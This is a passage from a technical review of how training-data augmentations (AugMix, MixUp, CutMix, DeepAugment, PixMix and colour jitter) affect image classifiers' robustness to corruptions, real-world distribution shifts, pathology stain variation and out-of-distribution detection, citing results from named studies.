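They use the closest augmentation because a network seems to need only a few similar examples. When they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error under impulse noise stayed low until its share of the mixture was nearly zero. An average over all augmentations would miss this because every dissimilar augmentation would count against the method.

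Mintun and colleagues then trained a network with each of the 512 possible subsets of nine AugMix operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between error and the distance from augmentation to corruption was above 0.6, with smaller distances corresponding to lower error. Including horizontal shifts brought a method closer to motion blur and lowered the error there. Including solarising did the same for impulse noise, since both create stray bright pixels. The distance predicted error poorly for brightness, and it failed to predict AutoAugment's error in fog.

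ImageNet-C̄ tests generalisation directly. It contains the ten corruptions least similar to ImageNet-C, chosen from 30 new ones, and a similar selection forms CIFAR-10-C̄. The severities were adjusted so that an ordinary network makes about as many errors on ImageNet-C̄ as on ImageNet-C, and the selection was fixed before any augmentation method was tested on it.

| Training, ResNet-50 | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C̄ | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C̄ |
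|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylised images | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Adversarial noise with blotches | 48.8% | 53.9% | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

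Every method's gain was smaller on the new corruptions than on the old ones. Patch Gaussian kept about an eighth of its gain and stylised images a third, while AugMix and DeepAugment kept more than half. On the CIFAR-10 benchmarks, AugMix lowered the error by 15.9 points on the old corruptions and 11.1 on the new ones, while Patch Gaussian lowered it by 10.0 and 3.3.

Even these figures depend heavily on a few corruptions. One of the ten is blue noise, which resembles impulse noise although the two are far apart on the measure, and another is the checkerboard of blanked-out squares. Without those two, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian have errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, against 57.4% for ordinary training, so their gains almost disappear. AugMix still does better, at 54.3%. DeepAugment with AugMix does best, at about 50%, but much of its gain comes from a single corruption, a striped pattern of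 one frequency, on which it lowered the error by 31 points.

The new corruptions don't seem inherently harder. Mintun and colleagues tested five networks whose robustness comes mainly from more training data or a different design, and three made fewer errors on ImageNet-C̄ than on ImageNet-C. But resemblance between the augmentations and the test corruptions can't explain everything, because stylised images look nothing like any ImageNet-C corruption, yet most of their gain disappeared too. Mintun and colleagues suggest that stylising mainly protects against high-frequency distortions, which are less common in the new set.

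PixMix seems to be an exception to the general decline. In tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, it lowered ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-C̄ from 61.0% to 44.3%, compared with 55.0% for plain MixUp and 56.5% for AugMix without its consistency loss. PixMix may generalise better, or it may gain from training on images that resemble the test corruptions. Several of the new corruptions lay waves or cloudy patterns over the image, and PixMix trains on images overlaid with fractals and other intricate patterns. Measuring the distance between PixMix's augmentations and these corruptions would help decide between the two explanations.

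### Recent methods on both benchmarks

In December 2025, Siedel and colleagues combined style transfer with synthetic training images. In each epoch, they replaced about half of the training photographs with pictures from a set of a million generated by a diffusion model. They restyled some of the photographs and a larger share of the synthetic pictures in the style of paintings, and also applied TrivialAugment. Restyling makes synthetic pictures much less like real ones by the standard measure of image quality, but it improved the classifiers. The researchers think restyling replaces unrealistic synthetic textures with arbitrary ones, so the network learns from the shapes, which are more accurate.

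With added noise and erasing, a WideResNet trained for 600 epochs reached 93.5% on CIFAR-10-C and 74.9% on CIFAR-100-C. NoisyMix, which had led the public RobustBench ranking for both datasets, reached 92.8% and 72.8% after equally long training. The margin was much larger on Tiny-ImageNet, at about 50% against 41%. Training this way takes two to three times as long as ordinary training.

On CIFAR-100-C, most of the gain came from the older techniques. TrivialAugment alone raised accuracy from 48.8% to 65.9%, and adding style transfer raised it to 70.1%. Adding the synthetic images to these two raised accuracy by only another 1.5 points, compared with 3.6 points on Tiny-ImageNet.

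Siedel and colleagues also tested their networks on the dissimilar corruptions. The table gives accuracy for a WideResNet-28-4 on CIFAR-100.

| Training | Clean images | CIFAR-100-C | CIFAR-100-C̄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 77.4% | 48.1% | 46.7% |
| MixUp and CutMix | 82.2% | 53.0% | 58.1% |
| AugMix | 78.8% | 63.0% | 58.3% |
| TrivialAugment | 81.9% | 65.0% | 58.6% |
| TrivialAugment and Noisy Feature Mixup | 82.3% | 68.3% | 62.5% |
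| Stylised synthetic images and TrivialAugment | 82.4% | 71.1% | 61.6% |
| The same with noise and random erasing | 81.3% | 72.9% | 62.7% |

Among the augmented networks, accuracy ranges over 20 points on the standard corruptions and less than 5 on the dissimilar ones. AugMix is ten points ahead of MixUp and CutMix on CIFAR-100-C but nearly level with them on CIFAR-100-C̄. TrivialAugment's result on the standard set probably benefits from its brightness and contrast operations, which are also test corruptions. On the dissimilar corruptions, all the methods still beat the baseline by more than 11 points, so augmentation brings some general robustness, but the specialised methods lose most of their advantage over general-purpose ones.

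That pattern did not hold on Tiny-ImageNet, where stylised synthetic images also led on the dissimilar corruptions, with 44.7% against 38.2% for MixUp and CutMix. Adding MixUp and CutMix to the stylised synthetic images lowered accuracy under corruption by about 2.5 points on both datasets.

*Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) changes the network's filters instead of the training images. During the first five epochs, the method repeatedly compares how the earliest filters respond to clean and corrupted versions of the same pictures. It selects the set of filters with the most stable responses, keeps the better half of that set, and replaces the rest with altered copies of the good ones, made by shuffling their input channels and flipping or transposing their weights. Training then continues as usual. The procedure adds almost nothing to the training time.

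Yang and colleagues report that this lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 72.4 on ImageNet-C but only from 79.4 to 78.2 on ImageNet-C̄, while clean accuracy fell from 75.7% to 74.5%. When added to AugMix, it improved mCE on ImageNet-C from 72.8 to 68.1 but slightly worsened it on ImageNet-C̄, from 74.8 to 75.4. A method that never trains on altered images can also be much more effective on the standard benchmark than on the dissimilar one.

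Their list of related work includes PRIME, by Modas and colleagues (2022), as an extension of AugMix-style mixing to spatial changes.

The same experiments further support plain MixUp. Without the filter selection, it had the lowest mCE on ImageNet-C̄ of the augmentations that Yang and colleagues tested on ResNet-50, at 71.4, compared with 74.8 for AugMix and 75.5 for TrivialAugment. In these tests AugMix lowered the mCE slightly more on the dissimilar corruptions than on the standard ones, unlike in the tests by Mintun and colleagues, so how much its benefit declines on dissimilar corruptions evidently depends on how the network was trained.

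On ImageNet-C, network design and the training recipe now matter about as much as the choice of augmentation. With a modern recipe and the filter selection, ResNet-50 reached an mCE of 61.5, and ConvNeXt-base, a larger and newer convolutional network, reached 50.7. In the comparison by Saikia and colleagues, the older combination of DeepAugment and AugMix brought a single network to 53.6. With the modern recipe alone, ConvNeXt-base scored 53.6 on ImageNet-C and 53.1 on ImageNet-C̄, and adding the filter selection improved both by about three points.

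## Real cameras, scanners and laboratories

Augmentation that reduces errors on simulated blur also reduces errors on real blurry photographs, but by less. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, collected 1,000 such photographs from Flickr by searching for ImageNet class names together with the word "blurry". The table compares errors on these photographs with average errors on the four blur corruptions of ImageNet-C.

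| Network | Error, simulated blur | Error, real blur | Gain, simulated | Gain, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 65% | 58.7% | – | – |
| With speckle noise | 62% | 56.9% | 3 | 1.8 |
| With stylised images | 61% | 56.7% | 4 | 2.0 |
| With AugMix | 54% | 54.4% | 11 | 4.3 |
| With DeepAugment | 55% | 54.2% | 10 | 4.5 |
| With DeepAugment and AugMix | 45% | 51.7% | 20 | 7.0 |
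| ResNet-152, ordinary training | 58% | 54.3% | 7 | 4.4 |

The networks rank similarly in both columns, so simulated blur is a reasonable guide to which methods help, though a poor guide to how much. DeepAugment combined with AugMix kept only about a third of its gain on real blur. AugMix alone did no better on real blur than a larger network with ordinary training, although it was four points ahead on simulated blur. The combination's gain can't come from better classification in general, because its error on clean ImageNet images was slightly higher than the baseline's (24.2% against 23.9%).

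With only 1,000 photographs, each error rate is uncertain by about three percentage points in either direction, and the small differences in the real-blur column could be due to chance. The photographs also have no sharp counterparts, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 58.7% error is due to blur.

### Blur from imperfect lenses

The shape of the blur may be one reason for the smaller gains. The defocus corruption in ImageNet-C spreads each point of light into an even disk, while a real lens can smear it into a comet or a three-pointed star, with different colours spreading differently. Müller, Braun and Keuper (2023), in *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations*, computed such shapes from the physics of lenses. In simplified form, the image of a single point is

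h = |F{P · exp(−2πi·W/λ)}|²

where P is 1 inside the lens opening and 0 outside it, W is the error in the light's path at each point of the opening, λ is the wavelength, and F is the Fourier transform. The program spreads every pixel of a photograph into the shape h, separately for red, green and blue.

Müller and colleagues tested 70 networks on ImageNet images with four types of lens error. They matched each blur in size to a disk-shaped blur, but accuracy and the ranking of the networks still varied with the blur's shape. Under the strongest astigmatism, an ordinary ResNet-50 lost almost 65 percentage points of accuracy, while one trained with DeepAugment lost 52.

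The training method OpticsAugment uses the computed blurs, blending each training image with a blurred copy of itself. On 100 ImageNet classes, it raised a ResNeXt-50's accuracy under lens blur by 21.7 points on average, and that of two small networks by about 10 points. The gain was smallest for the disk-shaped blur, which was absent from training. On the common corruptions, the ResNeXt-50 gained 6.8 points, but it did not improve under JPEG compression or contrast changes.

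These gains probably overstate the practical benefit. The training blurs came from the same family as the test blurs, the comparison networks had no other augmentation, and Müller and colleagues note that blur across a whole photograph is usually weaker in practice. They also took no pictures through faulty lenses, so the experiment is still a simulation, though a more realistic one.

### New photographs of the same classes

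Accuracy can fall on a new set of photographs even when none of them is distorted. Taori, Dave and colleagues tested 204 published ImageNet networks on several such sets in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020). One was ImageNetV2, which some of the same researchers had earlier collected by repeating the process used for the original ImageNet test set.

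More accurate networks also do better on ImageNetV2, and Taori and colleagues wanted to discount that effect. They fitted a curve β to 78 networks trained without any special attention to robustness. The curve predicts accuracy on the new photographs from accuracy on the old ones. A network's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats the prediction:

ρ = accuracy on the new set − β(accuracy on the original set)

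If the curve predicts 64% for a network that reaches 65%, ρ is one percentage point. The next table gives the results for ResNet-50.

| Training | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy under corruption | ρ on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 41.6% | −0.77 |
| Cutout | 77.1% | 43.8% | −0.65 |
| MixUp | 77.5% | 48.2% | −0.54 |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 44.7% | −1.10 |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 50.8% | −0.53 |
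| DeepAugment | 76.7% | 53.9% | +0.73 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8% | 58.3% | −0.08 |

DeepAugment and AugMix together raised accuracy under corruption by almost 17 points but effective robustness by only 0.7. The 0.7 gain may be chance, since three other ResNet-50s with ordinary training had effective robustness of −0.56, −0.36 and +0.31. CutMix has the lowest effective robustness in the table, and it also lowered that of the larger ResNet-101 from 0.01 to −0.39. CutMix's higher clean accuracy should still help on new photographs, though slightly less than the curve predicts.

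Across the networks with special training or extra data, robustness to simulated corruption correlated only weakly with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (0.24) and not at all on ObjectNet (−0.01), which shows objects in a variety of scenes. The correlations were higher on two sets of video frames (0.61 and 0.52), perhaps because video frames often contain real compression and motion blur. On one of these sets, ResNet-50's accuracy rose by 6.3 points after training with JPEG compression and by 4.0 after training with Gaussian noise, but such gains did not appear consistently on the other natural test sets.

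### How far the two findings conflict

Taori and colleagues conclude that robustness to synthetic distortion often brings little or no robustness to natural changes. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that gains on ImageNet-C do carry over to the real world, and they see their results as strong support for synthetic benchmarks. The two groups' measurements conflict much less than their conclusions do. Blurry photographs have damaged detail, much like the images in ImageNet-C, whereas ImageNetV2 mostly contains ordinary photographs that someone else selected. Training a network to cope with damaged detail should therefore help with blurry photographs, but there is no obvious reason for it to help with ImageNetV2.

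Both groups also found large gains on ImageNet-R, the collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions. Hendrycks and colleagues found that DeepAugment and AugMix combined reduced error from 63.9% to 53.2%. Taori and colleagues calculated an effective robustness of 11.2 points for the same combination, so the gain remains after they correct for clean accuracy.

Two further tests by Hendrycks and colleagues support the more cautious view. In one, they trained networks to recognise types of business in North American Google Street View pictures from a newer camera system. On pictures from an older camera system, the error rose from 27.2% to 28.6% with ordinary training and from 26.6% to 28.0% with AugMix. The increase was small, at 1.4 percentage points, and AugMix did not reduce it. On pictures from France, where shopfronts look different, the error was 56.7% with ordinary training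 and 55.4% with AugMix.

The other test used photographs of clothing, some of it heavily hidden behind other things, which is the situation that random erasing imitates. Random erasing raised mean average precision (higher is better) from 41.2 to 42.6 on heavily hidden clothing and from 77.6 to 78.9 on ordinary test pictures, so the loss due to real occlusion stayed at about 36 points. Tests with black squares on ImageNet photographs had suggested a much clearer benefit for Cutout and CutMix.

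### Stain and scanner colours in pathology

The best field evidence for colour augmentation comes from pathology. Laboratories stain thin slices of tissue with haematoxylin, which colours cell nuclei blue, and eosin, which colours most other structures pink. The shades vary between laboratories, so a network trained in one hospital often does badly on slides from another. Developers can vary the colours during training or normalise them by converting every slide to a standard palette.

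Tellez, Litjens and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the effects of data augmentation and stain color normalization*, compared the two approaches with material from nine laboratories. They trained small convolutional networks on four tasks:

- finding dividing cells in breast tissue
- finding tumour cells in lymph nodes
- finding epithelial cells (the cells that line glands) in prostate tissue
- telling apart nine types of tissue in colorectal cancer

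All the training slides came from one hospital, Radboud University Medical Center in Nijmegen. The researchers tested each network on slides from other laboratories and on one set from Radboud that was stained and scanned differently. They trained 760 networks, five for each combination of task, normalisation and augmentation.

The study added augmentations to the networks' training in stages, starting with only quarter turns and mirroring. The next stages added changes of scale and shape, noise and blur, and then brightness and contrast. The final stage added one of two types of colour change. One shifts hue and saturation, as ordinary colour jitter does. The other separates the image into its two stains, changes the strength of each, and recombines them.

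The table shows the AUROC averaged over the nine test sets. Here AUROC measures how well a network ranks patches that contain the target, such as tumour cells, above patches that do not.

| Colour normalisation | Turns and mirroring | Up to brightness and contrast | Plus strong hue and saturation changes | Plus light stain changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.672 | 0.716 | 0.947 | 0.949 |
| By a neural network | 0.918 | 0.933 | 0.943 | 0.946 |
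| By separating the stains | 0.867 | 0.872 | 0.932 | 0.915 |
| Conversion to greyscale | 0.863 | 0.939 | – | – |

Without normalisation, hue and saturation changes raised the average score from 0.716 to 0.947. On lymph nodes from one laboratory, the score rose from 0.177 to 0.973. The first figure is far below chance, which means the laboratory's colours had led the network to rank healthy tissue above tumours. On Radboud's own test slides, colour augmentation lowered the score by less than 1% on average.

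For networks trained with colour augmentation, normalisation brought no further gain on average. It also takes between 22 minutes and more than three and a half hours per slide, depending on the method. Tellez and colleagues therefore recommend colour augmentation in every case and treat normalisation as optional. The augmentation doesn't need to imitate real stains closely, since general hue and saturation changes worked about as well as stain-specific ones.

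Greyscale images with brightness and contrast changes came within 0.01 of the best average. Tissue structure evidently carries most of the information in these tasks, so a network that becomes less sensitive to colour loses little. In flower recognition, though, the loss of colour sensitivity reduced accuracy.

Tests like this show whether a training method works under real conditions, including differences that nobody thought to simulate. They can't show which augmentation caused a gain when several changed at once. Tellez and colleagues avoided this problem for hue and saturation by adding them in a separate step, but they added scaling, noise and blur together, so their design can't separate those effects. It also can't separate the effects of stains from those of scanners, because the laboratories differed in both.

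More recent studies deal mainly with normalisation, so they don't replicate the comparison. They use pathology foundation models, which are large networks, mostly transformers, pretrained on many unlabelled tissue images. In *When Do Histology Foundation Models Need Geometric Test-Time Augmentation?* (2026), these models averaged 94.0% accuracy on colorectal tissue with stain normalisation and 86.9% without it. Averaging predictions over rotated and mirrored copies of each image recovered only 0.3 points. *Beyond Diagnostic Performance* (2025) tested three foundation models on data from three unfamiliar sources. Normalisation changed accuracy by 0.2 to 13 points and improved it in only some cases.

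*SemaNorm* (2026) describes foundation models as relatively robust to stain variation and argues that normalisation still matters for other systems, though this conclusion favours the new normalisation method it proposes. A loss of seven points suggests that the foundation models' robustness is limited. This does not contradict Tellez and colleagues, who found normalisation dispensable only for networks trained with colour augmentation. Without colour augmentation, normalisation raised their average from 0.672 to as much as 0.918.

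### Brain scans and street scenes

Varied training images have also helped with brain scans. FP-CIT SPECT scans, used in diagnosing Parkinson's disease, look different depending on the camera and reconstruction software. A convolutional network trained on research scans with mixed image characteristics performed acceptably on a separate clinical sample, but the simpler methods tested alongside it did not. Its accuracy was not much lower than in settings with a single site or camera. The study is a proof of concept for training on varied images and did not test colour jitter, MixUp or CutMix.

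The closest evidence on CutMix comes from semantic segmentation, a related task in which a network assigns a class to every pixel. In *The Impact of CutMix on Reliability and Robustness in Semantic Segmentation*, Landgraf and Ulrich (2026) trained three convolutional networks and three transformers on photographs of city streets, with and without CutMix. They tested the networks on clear photographs and on versions with simulated fog at three densities.

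CutMix had little consistent effect on accuracy. In the densest fog, the average overlap between predicted and true regions barely changed for one convolutional network (0.568 to 0.567), fell for another (0.585 to 0.565) and rose for the third (0.573 to 0.605). Calibration error fell for all three, from 9–12% to 7–8%. In clear weather it was already about 3% and barely changed.

CutMix also made the networks' uncertainty more informative. Landgraf and Ulrich measured what share of the wrongly classified pixels fell in the more uncertain half of each image's pixels. In clear weather, CutMix raised this share from 73% to 84% for the smallest convolutional network and by four or five points for the other two. The share fell from 77% to 72% for the largest transformer, a drop they attribute to an unlucky choice of checkpoint.

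These results may not carry over to classification. Segmentation training can paste a region's labels along with its pixels, so each pixel can keep a single class. A classifier trained with CutMix learns fractional labels for whole images, which directly lowers its confidence.

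## Training experiments on the detection of unfamiliar inputs

MixUp has made detection worse in most experiments, although one of the first found an improvement. Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019), in *On Mixup Training*, trained a VGG-16 network on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. They used softmax confidence to separate STL-10 pictures from photographs of ImageNet classes absent from training, and from random noise. With MixUp at α = 0.4, AUROC rose from 0.806 to 0.833 on the unknown classes and from 0.733 to 0.959 on the noise. They also added increasing amounts of noise to familiar pictures. The ordinary network's confidence fell at first and then rose again as the noise grew stronger, while the MixUp network's confidence declined gradually.

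In the same year, Yun and colleagues found that MixUp and Cutout made detection much worse and that CutMix made it better. They too used softmax confidence to detect unfamiliar images, with a PyramidNet-200 trained on CIFAR-100. The table gives the AUROC for each of their seven sets of unfamiliar images.

| Unfamiliar images | Baseline | MixUp | Cutout | CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet, cropped | 0.889 | 0.716 | 0.856 | 0.924 |
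| Tiny-ImageNet, resized | 0.842 | 0.568 | 0.828 | 0.919 |
| LSUN scenes, cropped | 0.865 | 0.763 | 0.857 | 0.903 |
| LSUN scenes, resized | 0.864 | 0.590 | 0.840 | 0.937 |
| iSUN scenes | 0.851 | 0.570 | 0.828 | 0.930 |
| Uniform noise | 0.892 | 0.008 | 0.356 | 0.998 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.907 | 0.234 | 0.243 | 0.997 |
| Average | 0.873 | 0.493 | 0.687 | 0.944 |

Cutout's low average comes almost entirely from the two kinds of noise. On the five sets of photographs, Cutout lowered the average AUROC only from 0.862 to 0.842, while MixUp lowered it to 0.641 and CutMix raised it to 0.923.

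The noise results are sensitive to small changes in the classifier's confidence. The baseline had an AUROC of 0.892 on uniform noise, yet a threshold that accepts 95% of the CIFAR-100 images also accepted almost every noise image. Both can be true only if the noise images all received similar confidence, slightly above the threshold. A set of noise images therefore tests little more than one level of confidence, and a modest shift in that level can move the AUROC from nearly 1 to nearly 0.

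The two groups used different networks, training sets and unfamiliar images, and probably different amounts of mixing. On CIFAR-100, Yun and colleagues got their best MixUp accuracy with α = 1, which gives much softer labels than α = 0.4. Thulasidasan and colleagues found that stronger mixing can make a network too unsure. On clean CIFAR-10 images, they measured a calibration error of 1.9% with α = 0.4 and 10% with α = 1.

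One of their comparison results also looks odd. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by the same number, lowered AUROC on the unknown classes from 0.806 to 0.562. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a large benchmark of detection methods, found that temperature scaling slightly raised AUROC with all four training sets it tested. The drop to 0.562 may come from an extreme temperature, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on the experiment that produced it.

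Pinto, Yang and colleagues (2022) note in *RegMixup* that their results contradict those of Thulasidasan and colleagues. They trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 and measured accuracy, robustness and detection on the same networks. MixUp raised clean accuracy from 96.1% to 97.0% and accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 76.6% to 81.7%. But it worsened detection, lowering AUROC from 0.886 to 0.832 against CIFAR-100, from 0.864 to 0.840 against Tiny-ImageNet, and from 0.960 to 0.875 against SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

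Pinto and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a MixUp network is never trained on an unmixed image with a full label. It learns to spread its probability over several classes for every input, so its confidence on familiar images falls towards its confidence on unfamiliar ones. Yun and colleagues instead say that MixUp makes networks more overconfident on unfamiliar images. Either change lowers AUROC, so a lower AUROC can't show which explanation is right. But Pinto and colleagues also measured how spread out the predictions were on blends of two CIFAR-10 images. The MixUp network's predictions were spread out at almost every mixing weight, even where one image made up nearly the whole blend.

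### The PixMix comparison

Hendrycks and colleagues tested both robustness to corruption and detection of unfamiliar inputs in the PixMix experiments. The unfamiliar inputs were two kinds of noise, computer-generated blobs, textures, house numbers and two sets of scenes. The table gives the average AUROC.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.919 | 0.777 | 0.797 |
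| Cutout | 0.914 | 0.743 | 0.817 |
| MixUp | 0.882 | 0.717 | 0.722 |
| CutMix | 0.920 | 0.744 | 0.784 |
| AutoAugment | 0.932 | 0.804 | 0.844 |
| AugMix | 0.892 | 0.849 | 0.842 |
| PixMix | 0.970 | 0.893 | 0.857 |

MixUp had the lowest AUROC on all three datasets, although it reduced errors on corrupted images on all three. CutMix lowered the AUROC on CIFAR-100 by 0.033, whereas Yun and colleagues found a gain of 0.071 with the same training set. Whether CutMix improves detection evidently depends on the network or the test images.

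MixUp's AUROC on ImageNet was poor, but the area under the precision-recall curve rose slightly with MixUp, from 48.6% to 51.3%. The second measure depends more on the inputs a detector ranks as most unfamiliar, so the MixUp network may have ranked some unfamiliar inputs very well and others very badly.

PixMix came close to Outlier Exposure, which trains a network to make low-confidence predictions on a large collection of unrelated pictures. Outlier Exposure reached 0.984 on CIFAR-10 and 0.903 on CIFAR-100. PixMix's result surprised Hendrycks and colleagues because the method keeps an image's ordinary label after overlaying it with fractals, which should make strange patterns more familiar to the network.

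### Detection by appearance or by class

The comparisons so far varied the augmentation but did not show what a detector responds to. Mariani, Klomp and colleagues examined this in *The Effect of Covariate Shift and Network Training on Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) with a ResNet-34, changing one training choice at a time, including MixUp, random erasing, colour jitter, blur and weight decay. They used two detectors, softmax confidence and the Mahalanobis distance. The second fits a bell-shaped distribution to the features of each class and measures how far a new image lies from the nearest distribution, relative to the spread of the features.

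MixUp raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 but made softmax confidence worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Mariani and colleagues report detailed figures only for random erasing, so the effect of colour jitter in their experiments is unknown. The next table gives the AUROC without and with random erasing for some of their tests.

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
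|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.947 → 0.971 | 0.966 → 0.987 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.911 → 0.930 | 0.913 → 0.911 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.881 → 0.905 | 0.896 → 0.895 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.723 → 0.785 | 0.840 → 0.894 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 0.749 → 0.748 | 0.726 → 0.645 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.783 → 0.775 | 0.753 → 0.628 |

With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, erasing improved detection by softmax confidence in all six of Mariani and colleagues' tests. With CIFAR-100 and the Mahalanobis distance, it improved detection of house numbers and textures but worsened detection of all four sets of ordinary photographs. They suggest that a network trained on 100 classes, and on partly hidden objects, learns so many features that an unfamiliar photograph usually contains some of them. They offer the same explanation for MixUp. The mathematical models of feature learning also suggest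 that learning more features can make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect.

Networks trained without weight decay detected unfamiliar inputs less well than other networks of similar accuracy. In the PixMix comparison, the CIFAR networks trained with MixUp had a fifth of the weight decay of the rest, which may explain part of MixUp's deficit there. Results also depend on how researchers shrink unfamiliar images to 32 by 32 pixels. Some resizing methods leave visible noise, which is also present in the resized copies of Tiny-ImageNet and LSUN that many papers have used. The resizing method greatly changed the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance but had less effect on that of softmax confidence.

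Noise in the resized copies may have inflated CutMix's advantage in the tests by Yun and colleagues, who took their test sets from the papers that established these copies as a benchmark. CutMix raised AUROC by 0.077 and 0.073 on the resized sets and by 0.035 and 0.038 on the cropped ones. MixUp lowered AUROC, and the drop was also larger on the resized sets. The OpenOOD benchmark leaves out the resized copies because their artefacts make detection trivial.

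Mariani and colleagues conclude that detectors rely mainly on covariate shift and largely ignore differences in class. Besides the resizing test, they cite a correlation across networks and detectors. Tiny-ImageNet and Places, a collection of scenes, contain some pictures of CIFAR-10 classes and some of other classes. Networks and detectors that were better at separating one group from the CIFAR-10 test images were also better at separating the other. They argue that if detectors responded to class, an improvement on pictures of unknown classes should not come with an improvement on pictures of known ones.

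The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems because both AUROC figures use the same CIFAR-10 test images for comparison, so any training that raises confidence on those images tends to raise both figures. Class also matters in some tests. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images come from the same larger collection and look much alike, but softmax confidence in Mariani and colleagues' baseline separated them with an AUROC of 0.881.

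A more modest version of their claim is easier to defend. A detector has only the network's features to work from, so it can't separate unusual features caused by an unknown class from those caused by a different camera or resizing method. Training a network to ignore noise, blur or colour should therefore remove a signal that detectors can use when unfamiliar pictures differ in those respects. Losing that signal lowers the AUROC on a benchmark, but in use the same signal makes a detector reject blurred images of classes the network knows, such as cats.

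### Accepting distorted images of familiar classes

Full-spectrum detection measures this drawback by adding altered pictures of familiar classes to the images that a detector should accept. For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues started with 45,000 ordinary validation images and added 10,000 images from ImageNet-C, the 30,000 drawings and other renditions in ImageNet-R, and the 10,000 new photographs in ImageNetV2. They kept the same unfamiliar images and divided them into a "near" group, which is hard to detect, and a "far" group, which is easier.

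On the near group, the AUROC of most detectors fell by more than 0.10. For an ordinary ResNet-50 using softmax confidence, it fell from 0.760 to 0.608. Altered images make up slightly more than half of the familiar set, which implies an AUROC of about 0.47 for the altered images alone. More than half the time, then, this detector rated a drawn or distorted picture of a known class as less familiar than a photograph of an unknown one.

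Augmentation reduced this problem but did not solve it. AugMix raised the near AUROC to 0.631, which implies about 0.50, or chance level, for the altered images. DeepAugment raised it to 0.635. AugMix produced a larger gain, from 0.612 to 0.697, with SHE, a detector that compares an image's penultimate-layer features with a stored average for the predicted class.

The results on the far group were mixed. With SHE, AugMix left the AUROC at 0.83, but RandAugment and PixMix lowered it to about 0.77. With GradNorm, a detector based on the size of gradients, PixMix lowered it from 0.835 to 0.700. Zhang and colleagues leave the reasons to future research. Renditions outnumber corrupted images three to one in this test, so the figures reflect changes of style more than noise or fog.

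### Logit shrinkage in newer pretrained networks

Developers often start from the networks distributed with torchvision, PyTorch's image library, which offers an older and a newer version of many designs. The newer ResNet-50 classifies 80.9% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 76.2% for the older one. Researchers had generally found that more accurate classifiers are also better at detecting unfamiliar inputs, but in 2025 Xiong, Xu and Yao showed in *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection* that the newer torchvision networks are worse at it than the older ones. They reported that AUROC was about 12 percentage points lower for the newer ResNet-50. In their detailed figures for the maximum logit, it was about 10 points lower, falling from 0.830 to 0.728, and the share of unfamiliar images accepted at the usual 95% threshold rose from 53% to 85%. They found similar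 losses in other convolutional designs and in transformers.

The size of the drop depends on the detector. ASH, which removes most of the penultimate activations before computing the logits, fell from 0.840 to 0.535, close to chance. The nearest-neighbour score, which doesn't use the logits, fell only from 0.806 to 0.799.

Compared with the older training recipe, the newer one adds random erasing, TrivialAugment, MixUp and label smoothing, trains for longer, adjusts the weight decay and averages the network's weights over the course of training. Label smoothing moves a small part of each label to the other classes. With ten classes and a strength of 0.1, the correct class gets 0.91 and each of the others 0.01.

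To find the cause, Xiong and colleagues trained 18-layer ResNets from scratch on 200 ImageNet classes, adding one element at a time. Only MixUp and label smoothing clearly worsened detection with the maximum-logit score. MixUp raised accuracy from 86.4% to 86.9% but lowered AUROC from 0.870 to 0.840. Random erasing, TrivialAugment and the changes to the training schedule had little effect. With the nearest-neighbour score, no single change moved the AUROC by more than about 0.01. They did not test CutMix separately in this comparison, although Siedel and colleagues say it is also part of the newer recipe.

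The closest available evidence on colour jitter is the small effect of TrivialAugment, which includes colour changes. This suggests that moderate colour changes neither help nor harm detection much.

Xiong and colleagues explain the effect of mixed and smoothed labels with two propositions. The first is that a training step raises the largest logit by less with smoothed or mixed labels than with ordinary ones. Under cross-entropy, each training step changes a class's logit in proportion to the label minus the predicted probability. Suppose a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.95. With an ordinary label of 1, the difference is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05. It stays positive however confident the network becomes, so the logit keeps growing. With a smoothed label of 0.91, the difference is −0.04, so training lowers the logit. The fractional labels of MixUp limit the logit in the same way.

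If the maximum logit of every image shrank by the same percentage, the images would keep their order and the AUROC would not change. According to the second proposition, detection gets worse when the maximum logits of familiar images shrink by a larger percentage than those of unfamiliar ones. For example, if a familiar image has a maximum logit of 20 and an unfamiliar one has 12, shrinking them by 40% and 20% gives 12 and 9.6. The familiar image still ranks higher, but its lead has fallen from 8 to 2.4. Another familiar image that started at 15 would drop to 9, and the detector would wrongly rank it below the unfamiliar one.

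If r_f and r_u are the reductions for familiar and unfamiliar images, the loss of AUROC grows with

(r_f − r_u) / (1 − r_u)

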